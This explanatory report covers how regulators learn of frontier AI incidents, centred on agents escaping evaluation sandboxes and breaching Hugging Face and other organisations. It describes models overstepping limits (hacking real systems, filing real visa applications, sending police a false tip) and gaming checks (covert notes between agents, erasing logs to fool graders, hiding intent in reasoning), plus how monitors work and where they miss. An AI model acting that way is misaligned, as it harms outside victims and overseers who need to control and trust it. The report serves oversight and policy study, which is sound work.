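# How Overseers Learn What Frontier AI Developers Have Done: Incident Reports, Whistleblowers, Monitoring and Information Sharing

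## What overseers need to learn and how it reaches them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes these models as systems that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can then perform a variety of tasks. The main developers include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the six members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum (*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026).

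A model is a trained program that takes in text or other data and produces an output. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to work through a task over many steps. An evaluation is a test of what a model can or will do. Fortune (2026) describes an evaluation run as a session in which a model gets a task inside a controlled environment and its actions go into a log for review. The controlled environment, called a sandbox, is a computer system that is supposed to have no path to the rest of the company's network or to the internet.

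Training, testing and internal use (a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, for its own work) happen inside the company, so overseers mostly hear about them afterwards. Overseers are people outside the company's management who have a duty or mandate to check its conduct. In the United States they include Congress, state authorities and several federal bodies, among them the National Security Agency (NSA), the standards body NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology) and the civilian cyber defence agency CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). Federal documents now use the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because of an executive order mentioned in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The European Commission has an AI Office and Britain has an AI Security Institute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates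 frontier models, works with both. It has also run pilot risk assessments with five developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam believed the event was unprecedented but said he could not be sure because reporting was still voluntary. He slightly overstated this, since some jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* supports his main point, noting that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, the AI companies, the companies their agents breached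 and government evaluators. METR's May 2026 catalogue of 44 incidents with agents inside four companies likewise relied on non-public material that the companies chose to share.

### Events and decisions

Overseers need to know what an AI system did and what the people in charge of it decided. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an example of the former. During a test in 2026, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice page failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, and the department processed none of them.

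Overseers also need to learn about developers' decisions. On June 27, 2026, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about a port sweep, a systematic search for open connections, inside the company's research network. Responders traced it to agents in a running cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

These leave different traces. The visa forms went to a government website, so a record could exist outside Anthropic even if Anthropic noticed nothing. Nobody outside OpenAI received the advice of June 27, and outsiders can read about it because OpenAI included it in a technical report in August. A channel that works well for break-ins may therefore miss a warning that staff saw and set aside.

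After Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests, Greg Casar and 21 other members of Congress sent it a list of questions (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They asked when each model got into other companies' systems, what data it reached, whether anyone had warned Anthropic beforehand, and which internal protocols govern when staff must tell leadership or the government. Three weeks later, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions, including those about prior warnings and protocols.

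### Incidents, near misses and what people do about them

An incident is an event in which an AI system or its developer caused harm or broke a safety or security limit. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Definitions vary, which affects incident counts. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as any event that caused or could have caused harm, so every near miss also counts as an incident.

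In voluntary guidance dated October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reproduces the definition. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that tricks the agent, because the agencies treat those actions as instructed.

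The definitions can classify the same event differently. In July 2026 an Anthropic model, working on randomly selected websites in an automated test, sent Philadelphia police a fabricated tip about an unsolved homicide. The tip went into a spam filter, according to AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, a commentator's newsletter. This was a near miss judged by its effects on the police, but it looks more like a full control incident under the agencies' test, if a false tip counts as "significant".

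The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of findings and information about threats among developers, researchers and governments, mostly before anything has gone wrong, and it depends on trust. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because the law requires it. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it. The developer's own staff do most of this work, and an authority that receives reports may have no one who can act on them.

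The Forum would keep the reporting of most near misses voluntary because it thinks broad mandatory duties make serious reports harder to find and lead companies to share less. GovAI wants the mandatory regimes to cover near misses. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, which is a reason for some caution about its advice, but its concern about volume is fair.

### The chain from event to publication

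For an authority to learn of an event through the developer, a whole series of things has to go right.

1. **Event.** An agent does something, or a person decides something.
2. **Detection.** Someone at the developer notices. This is harder than it sounds. People familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that the company often runs many evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. The system the models run on during evaluation is not under monitoring by default, according to the same reporting in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.
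3. **Attribution.** Someone establishes whose system or which person was behind the event. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the breach as a customer worried about its own data, and found evidence three days later that its own agents were the intruders, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) relates.
4. **Internal escalation.** Whoever noticed tells someone with the power to stop the work or inform outsiders. An OpenAI team saw agents passing messages to one another in late May. In early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not see what those messages meant.
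5. **Judgement that the event is reportable.** Somebody compares the facts with a legal threshold, and thresholds differ. California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below theirs, while OpenAI did notify the EU.
6. **Notice to an authority**, and to the people or companies affected.
7. **Sharing or publication.** Other developers, researchers and the public find out.

These steps can happen in a different order. Hugging Face, for example, published its account of the break-in before anyone had worked out whose agents had done it. The process also differs between decisions and events. Detecting and attributing a decision takes no effort, because the person who made it knows about it. Escalating it and judging what to report are difficult, because staff may have to report on themselves or their managers.

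### Delay, coverage and completeness

There are three delays between an event and its disclosure. The detection delay is the time from the event to the developer's discovery of it. The notification delay is the time from discovery until the developer tells an authority or the affected party. The publication delay is the time from discovery to public disclosure.

The Philadelphia tip has usable dates for all three delays. The model sent it on July 18. Anthropic found it on September 28, a detection delay of 72 days, and told the police nine days later, on October 7. The press had the story by October 9, so the publication delay, counted from discovery, was at most eleven days. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months, but for nearly all of that time Anthropic did not know about the tip. A legal deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened only the nine days between discovery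 and the report to the police.

Published figures often combine the delay in detecting an incident with the delay in publishing it. The security company Manifold keeps a ledger of 59 publicly reported cases of agents doing harm that their operators did not intend, and IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the median time to disclosure as 70 days. Manifold counts from the agent's first action, so this figure includes both delays. The ledger also omits incidents that never became public, so the true typical delay could be much longer.

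Coverage is the share of relevant events that a channel can pick up. (Wei and Heim use the word a little differently, for the range of people from whom a system solicits reports.) Aviation is an example of good coverage. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US regulator's reporting systems. Most of those reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Employees of the air traffic organisation supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7% already received from other sources.

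Nobody can give a figure like 91% for frontier AI, because nobody knows the total. Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that if reported harms double, systems may be failing more often, detection may have improved, or people may be using AI twice as much. There is one partial exception. After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a model had got into real systems, about one in 23,500. This is a rate for cybersecurity tests in which the model could have reached the internet, and it doesn't cover training or internal use. In September, Casar was still asking which period and which models the runs covered.

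Completeness is how much of the important information about an event a report includes. Only 24% of the incidents in Manifold's ledger came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version. Completeness also conflicts with speed. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a deadline which assumes the developer has already found the root cause will produce premature and unreliable reports. A short first notice, with a fuller report later, would avoid much of this problem.

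### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a developer detects a given event with probability 0.8, judges it reportable with probability 0.5 and then files the report with probability 0.9. These numbers are invented, and each of the later two assumes that the step before it succeeded. The authority learns of the event with probability

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36.

Each of the three steps looks tolerable on its own, but together they leave the authority unaware of almost two in three events. Perfect compliance with the filing duty would raise the share it learns about to only 40%. Raising the middle step from 0.5 to 0.75, by defining reportable events more clearly or broadly, would raise that share to 54%.

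If a second channel, such as employees who go to the authority themselves, works 30% of the time and is independent of the first, both channels fail with probability 0.64 × 0.70 = 0.448, and the authority learns of about 55% of events.

The combined total depends heavily on the assumption that the two channels are independent. If employees only reported events that the company reported anyway, the total would stay at 36%. If they only reported events the company kept to itself, it would be 66%. If an employee can pass on only what someone at the company has noticed, the 0.8 for detection limits what both channels together can report, however brave the staff are.

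Real channels tend to share weak points of this kind, and the most important is their reliance on the developer's own logs. If nobody recorded or read what an agent did, the company has nothing to report, the employee has nothing to leak and an invited investigator has little to examine. Even when the logs exist, the developer decides who sees them. Anthropic told Congress that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the three hacks, and Casar replied that no one outside the company could evaluate this claim while it withheld the logs. Victims are a more independent source, but they miss incidents too. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the break-in.

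Channels can also weaken each other. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will tell each other less if telling other developers about a problem triggers a legal duty to report it.

### What late information is still good for

Information about an incident stops being useful for containment before it stops being useful for anything else. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one incident in which a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. No report to an authority would have been quick enough to prevent that. Participants in a NIST workshop had the same concern, that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A later notice can still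 let a victim replace stolen passwords and look for whatever the agent left behind, but the passwords may keep working for as long as the notice is delayed.

Warnings to others stay useful for longer. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on July 21. Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and by July 24 had identified its three incidents, the earliest from April. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that ran the tests had known that the test machines were connected to the internet, so if OpenAI had waited another month to disclose the breach, the tests might well have continued on the same open connection for another month.

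Evidence is also lost over time. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* notes that AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce afterwards. Investigators therefore depend on records from the time, but victims delete their logs on a schedule. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga urges companies to keep audit logs long enough to allow for late notice, noting that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach there. An organisation that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had only the developer's account of what happened.

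Courts and regulators can hold a developer liable years after the event if the records survive. The United States has no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, but the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that concealed known weaknesses, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. Using information to establish liability interferes with its other uses. A candid report of what engineers knew, and when, helps to prevent the next incident, but Hoefer observes that it could be just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems in other industries rarely serve both learning and accountability, because fines deter people from making the reports that learning depends on.

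Overseers can tolerate the most delay when they use information to correct the rules. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience lists this use among the main reasons for incident reporting, alongside fast response and early warning. A legislature can learn from an event that is six months old, but the lessons become outdated as models change. In Anthropic's three incidents, the oldest model carried on attacking after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Three incidents are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a regulator who hears about last year's model may be writing rules for behaviour that has since changed.

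## How a developer discovers what its own systems did

A developer's oldest source of information about its own agents is ordinary security software, which monitors the network and raises an alert when something resembles an intrusion, such as a port sweep, unusual requests for credentials or a server that stops responding. Engineers built these tools to catch human attackers, but the tools also work on agents because an agent acting without permission on a network does many of the same things. At an AI company, however, cybersecurity evaluations generate suspicious traffic on purpose, so responders can easily attribute almost any alert to a test.

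Agents also leave transcripts of the commands they issued and the replies they got. These are the fullest record there is, but somebody has to read them. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said in Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) that he was not sure why frontier labs don't analyse their agents' logs, a practice he called "101 of agent monitoring". Part of the reason is the volume of data.

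Frontier models usually reason in writing before they act. This text is called the chain of thought, and a second model can review it in place of a person, looking for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that such a reviewer catches a good deal of misbehavior because models often state their plans outright, for example by writing "Let's hack".

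Employees also notice unexpected behaviour while doing other work. A researcher who opens a transcript to find out why a task failed may come across behaviour that no alert covers. The developer can learn of something entirely new this way, but only if the researcher thinks it odd enough to mention and knows whom to tell.

### From the research team to the incident team

Security alerts go by a fixed route to on-call responders, who can open an incident and bring in the leaders responsible for handling it. Before August 2026, OpenAI seems to have had no equally clear procedure for escalating researchers' odd observations. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI acknowledges that agents can behave in ways that don't fit its traditional safety or security categories, and that recognising such behaviour may take several specialist teams.

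The same behaviour can look routine to both the people who train models and the security staff. Trainers are used to models cheating on their tasks. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, describes it as common, and constantly patches new examples. Security staff see a compromised server and repair it. Recognising that a group of agents is getting round its limits and sharing methods requires what both teams know.

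### The Hugging Face timeline

ExploitGym, the evaluation at the centre of the case, tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, with production safeguards switched off, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The research model was responsible for most of the activity. The dates here come from OpenAI, and times are in UTC.

| Date (2026) | Event | What OpenAI's staff knew or did | Link that failed |
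|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents on a shared internal server | Nobody appears to have noticed | No monitoring |
| Around May 26 | Agents reach the internet from runs that should not allow it | An internal team sees this, and some of the messages | Seen, but not escalated effectively |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert about a port sweep | Responders trace it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | Escalated and misjudged |
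| July 5 | An alert follows the failure of the shared server late on July 4 | Responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it, and rebuild it | Escalated, but its wider meaning missed |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations restart | Incident leaders do not grasp what the agents' messages mean | The same misjudgement |
| July 8 to 13 | Agents regain internet access on July 8 and are inside Hugging Face from July 11 to 13 | OpenAI does not notice | No reasoning monitors on these evaluations |
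| July 16 and 17 | Hugging Face publishes news of a break-in | OpenAI contacts it as a customer worried about its own data | Attribution |
| July 19 | A security tool raises an alert at 12:03 | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 | Detection works, late |
| July 20 | The two companies compare stolen credentials | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face | |
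| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly | | |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report | | |

Someone at OpenAI is first known to have seen the behaviour in late May, 46 days before the intrusion. The team saw both the messages between agents and the forbidden internet access, which later proved important, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not understand what was happening. Either the team's observation was never passed on, or its significance was lost as it was reported upward. OpenAI was still reviewing its detection and response practices when it published the report.

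The decision on June 27 is harder to excuse. The responders did good work in tracing the port sweep to ExploitGym and finding that agents were using the server to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run could continue. There is a case for that advice, because stopping every hacking test that produces something that looks like hacking would stop a lot of legitimate research. But tracing the traffic to a known test didn't make it acceptable, since nobody had designed the test to let agents talk to one another or use a shared company server to reach other machines.

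Stopping the run might not have prevented the break-in on its own. The behaviour had appeared in training as well as in this evaluation, and the agents that rebuilt the message board on July 8 came from a model that had trained while the first board and the unintended internet access existed. But stopping would have forced someone to decide on what terms to restart, with two weeks to spare.

The July 5 alert followed an outage that the agents had caused by overloading the server, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Responders found the unauthorised accounts and software during the recovery. They acted quickly where an existing procedure applied, and within about a day they had taken the server offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt the server and reported the flaw to the outside company that makes the software. But they assumed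 that the server was the problem. The evaluations restarted on July 7, and agents were back on the internet at 12:06 a.m. on July 8.

OpenAI missed the next stage because it wasn't looking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these evaluations. Useful evidence from outside July also went unread. When OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning and actions recorded during training, it found that the research model's agents had increasingly probed out-of-bounds parts of their environment and that training had rewarded some of them for it, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports.

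Internal use of a different model went better that summer, apparently because OpenAI was monitoring it. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the commentator Zvi discusses a July post in which OpenAI described problems with an unreleased general-purpose model that its own staff were using. Through monitoring, OpenAI found behaviour that the evaluations had missed, and it took the model offline to build new safeguards. The company could therefore catch misbehaviour and pause to address it where it had chosen to monitor.

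### What the delays measure

Several different clocks run through the case, and the choice of clock changes how bad the result looks.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team's sighting, May 26 | Alert of July 19 | 54 |
| Port sweep alert, June 27 | Alert of July 19 | 22 |
| Outage alert, July 5 | Alert of July 19 | 14 |
| Start of the intrusion, July 11 | Alert of July 19 | 8 |
| Alert of July 19 | Hugging Face told, July 20 | 1 |
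| Alert of July 19 | Public disclosure, July 21 | 2 |
| Alert of July 19 | Technical report, August 26 | 38 |

The detection delay for the intrusion was 8 days, or 9 if measured to when OpenAI understood whose intrusion it was. The notification delay was one day, which is very good by the standards of 2026. An overseer who judged OpenAI only on notification delay would rate it highly.

The 54 days are how long the company held a warning that the right people did not act on. The detection delay was close to zero, because the team saw the forbidden internet access at about the time it happened. Any rule with a deadline that starts when the developer discovers an event therefore has to settle whether a sighting by one research team counts as discovery by the company. If it doesn't count, a developer can comply fully while a warning stays with its researchers for weeks.

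All three alerts, on June 27, July 5 and July 19, also fell on a weekend, as did most of the intrusion. Agents keep working at weekends, when a company often relies on a few people on call. Those people need the authority to stop a run or a quick way to reach someone who has it.

### Where the accounts differ

*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gave the first inside account, before OpenAI had published its technical report. Reuters' sources said that staff found clues in internal logs over the weekend of July 18 and 19, and that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post of July 16. Reuters could not establish what had prompted the search. OpenAI later said it was the alert at 12:03 on July 19. The dates in the two accounts are consistent, but the accounts leave different impressions of how much OpenAI's own vigilance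 contributed to the discovery.

In a passage about the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's (2026) first public statement, on July 21, said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which suggested that OpenAI had detected the attack itself. According to the technical report, the alert was set off on July 19 by agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, in activity that contributed nothing to the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in had ended six days earlier without OpenAI noticing, and Hugging Face had detected and stopped it.

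OpenAI was therefore somewhat lucky to find out when it did. While investigating the July 19 alert, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison (2026) highlights this detail from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone that Sunday, OpenAI might not have found out until Hugging Face identified it. That could have happened fairly soon, because Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

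The sources also disagree about when the companies first made contact. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and three other people told Reuters that the companies first communicated about the hack on or around July 20. OpenAI dates its first message to July 17, when it wrote as a customer. Both accounts may be right if Wolf did not count a customer's routine question as contact about the hack. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's story contained several inaccuracies but did not respond when asked to describe them.

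Hugging Face's reconstruction of the intrusion starts earlier than OpenAI's dates. It counts about 17,600 attacker actions between 02:28 on July 9 and 14:14 on July 13, as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). That span is nearly four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for roughly two and a half, according to the passage in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*. The difference is mostly a matter of definition, since Hugging Face also counts an opening stage in which the agents worked through other companies' systems.

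The two companies also had different evidence. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning, in which they often stated what they were doing. Hugging Face had logs from its platform and from a code sandbox the agents had used, and it needed an AI model to decipher much of what they had hidden. A victim can learn a good deal from its own machines about what happened on them, but almost nothing about why. Hugging Face's total includes only the actions it could recover. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that when Hugging Face first disclosed the breach, it could say that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model was behind it.

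There is no second account of the May and June decisions in comparable detail. Reuters' sources described notes in which agents explained how to get free of OpenAI's constraints, and one source mentioned earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected, but Reuters could not tie either to the July break-in. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, covered only July 7 to 13, Fortune reports. That period starts on the day of the restart, so it leaves out the May sighting, the June 27 advice and the July 5 response. Outsiders therefore rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the decisions that mattered most.

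### The first response and the new rules

OpenAI began stopping the evaluation 5 hours and 34 minutes after the July 19 alert. In that time, the agents read 956 secrets from a company store, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, and gained control of a research cluster. Early on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

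Switching off the models took longer. By July 23 staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, and on July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model itself. On July 29, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic. An overseer who orders a developer to stop using a model should probably ask how the developer knows where the model is running.

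The new incident process sets out which behaviours staff must escalate and how urgently, the route for reports from monitors and employees, which teams must take part, and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. It fits what went wrong fairly well. The route for employees' reports addresses the problem in May, the rules on urgency address the problem on June 27, and the requirement that a named person approve restarts addresses the problem on July 7.

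OpenAI also aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a monitor raising a concern. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If both limits are met, at most an hour passes between a serious concern and a pause. OpenAI is working on tools that would end an evaluation if nobody responds.

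The pause rule reverses the default of June 27, when the run continued unless somebody thought it should stop. Under the new rule, the responders would have found it harder to let the run continue after the port sweep, because they knew the alert was genuine. But the rule applies only to likely violations of a critical security boundary. A person or program still has to classify an alert that way, and the on-call staff on June 27 might have rated theirs as less serious. The rule's effect will depend largely on how the severity levels are worded and whether staff feel free to use the highest one on a weekend.

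OpenAI's technical report of August 26 says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary on its website, dated the same day, says they "should have".

### How far monitoring reached by late 2026

METR and Redwood Research also separately reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. Each sent one researcher to work on the company's premises between July 21 and August 11. They judged the system as it stood on July 21 because OpenAI was expanding it while they worked (The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

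CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate that the system was set up to cover 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. That would leave 6% to 25% of the traffic unmonitored, however good the monitor was at recognising trouble. METR also found several ways in which an agent could have avoided monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the patches.

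OpenAI also seems to have monitored only part of its training. The message board first appeared during reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. OpenAI wrote in its August summary that before the incident it had been monitoring "many of our frontier RL training runs", which implies it was not monitoring all of them. According to the technical report, this kind of monitoring had historically concentrated on internal coding rather than research work.

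Coverage then grew quickly. In August, OpenAI began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that by late October the system covered every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, as well as all internal use of the coding agent Codex. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) claimed that monitoring also covered all internal deployments that use tools.

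The system works in stages, which OpenAI set out in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Small classifiers called activation probes first scan patterns inside the model and flag anything suspicious. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If that looks bad, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and serious cases go to people. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that a random 5% of the activity the probes clear also goes to the reviewer. As a safety net this is thin for a single event and decent for a habit. If the probes missed 20 separate stretches of misbehaviour, and OpenAI sampled each independently, the reviewer would see at least one of them with probability

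1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Frontier training runs and Codex traffic go straight to the reviewing model without passing through the probes. That model checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. An agent can do a lot in one long turn, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

OpenAI replayed the July incident through the new system and found that it would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Those times probably count from an escape on the night of July 9 rather than the first one, because OpenAI's own timeline has agents reaching the open internet about 76 hours before the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server. The test also favors the new system, because OpenAI built it knowing what had happened in July.

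An event on September 20 is better evidence because nobody had seen it beforehand. A research model in training found a way to the live internet from an environment that should have had no access to it. The Tribune reports that monitors flagged the event within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. In November, OpenAI said it had since built a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. Eighteen minutes is a large improvement on the eight days in the July case, though that case involved many agents passing notes and this was a single escape by one model.

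### Written reasoning as evidence

Much of this system relies on the models' written reasoning, as did OpenAI's reconstruction of the July events. The reasoning was a good record in that case. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to fool the automated graders, and that their reasoning was highly explicit about this. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. OpenAI has since recommended that developers keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, one of several practices described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

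Tamper-proof storage preserves what a model wrote, but it can't help if training has changed what the model writes. In OpenAI's 2025 experiments, when researchers penalised a model for "bad thoughts" about cheating, most of the cheating continued and the model learned to hide its intent.

OpenAI aims not to grade models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it has done so by accident, and it investigated the consequences. *A review of Investigating the consequences of accidentally …* found that the results removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. The reviewer still saw a small chance, tentatively 3%, that the training had taught the models to leave worrying goals out of their reasoning. In that case OpenAI would have lost evidence of misalignment without knowing it.

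Developers now base decisions on this kind of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company counts misalignment flags at each stage of reinforcement learning and uses the counts in deciding whether a run should continue. A falling count could mean that the model is behaving better or that it has stopped writing down what it does. To tell which, an overseer would need to know whether training had penalized the model's reasoning, and would want a check that compares that reasoning with what the model did.

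## How late other incidents of 2026 came to light

OpenAI took eight days to notice that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most of the other incidents that became public in 2026 took months to notice, and many came to light only because a developer reviewed old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure of July 21. Blank cells in the table mark dates that do not appear to be public.

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to the affected party or an authority | Publication | Who brought it to light |
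|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations during tests | Earliest in April 2026 | July 23 and 24 | July 27 (one organisation still out of reach on July 30) | July 30 | Anthropic, searching its transcripts |
| A fourth Anthropic test incident | January 2026 | August | | September | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies during a test | May 2026 | Late July | | September 18 | The evaluator Irregular told Google; The Wall Street Journal asked Google about it |
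| Meta's model enters one company during a test | | | | About August 6 | Meta |
| OpenAI's agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | About September 23 | OpenAI told the agency; the prime minister told the public |
| OpenAI's agents act on three other Australian government sites | June | Mid-August | | By September 28 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents use US government sites in unexpected ways | | | | Late September | OpenAI |
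| Anthropic's models file 20 visa applications | 19 in August 2025, one in May 2026 | Late September 2026 | October 8 | October 9 | Anthropic told the government; the press and the State Department gave the details |
| Anthropic's model sends Philadelphia police a false tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 | Anthropic and the police |

The year given for the visa applications comes from a State Department official, quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). Hoefer dates the applications "across May and August", which reads as though they were all in 2026. The date given for Meta is based on a remark by Irregular's spokesperson, in ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), that Anthropic had disclosed the same problem a week earlier.

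The American sites in OpenAI's case belonged to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. OpenAI said the agents had read public information there and that it had found no sign of a compromise. On the same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had unsuccessfully attacked an Education Department site.

### One fault, several developers

The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta all happened in tests by Irregular, a company that builds and runs hacking exercises for AI developers. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information, called the flag. The test machines should have been offline, but they were connected to the internet. Anthropic had told its models in the prompt that they had no internet access, and it had set no limits on where they could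 look for the flag.

The open connection became dangerous when a model could not reach its fictional target, or when the target shared its name with something real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business in four runs because the fictional company had the same name as an active website. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini targeted a real company for much the same reason. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it had found in a public repository in the other two.

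It isn't clear who was responsible for checking the connection. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how the tests would run. The fault had existed since at least January, and none of the companies caught it during the tests.

Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and told Irregular on July 27. Irregular says it notified all the affected developers in late July, so Google knew within about ten days of the announcement. Meta published about a week after Anthropic, but Google said nothing publicly until September.

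The detection delays in these tests therefore mostly reflect how long before July 21 each break-in happened, and are a poor measure of how hard it was to spot. The April incident was detected after about three months and the May ones after about two, all within the same two weeks.

### What the searches missed

Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs, but these were not the full set. It had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant runs, because there were so many and the company wanted to disclose quickly. The agent overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the January incident among these transcripts in August, while assembling material for METR's independent investigation, as Anthropic explained in its follow-up assessment. This raised the number of runs in which a model had got into real systems from six to seven.

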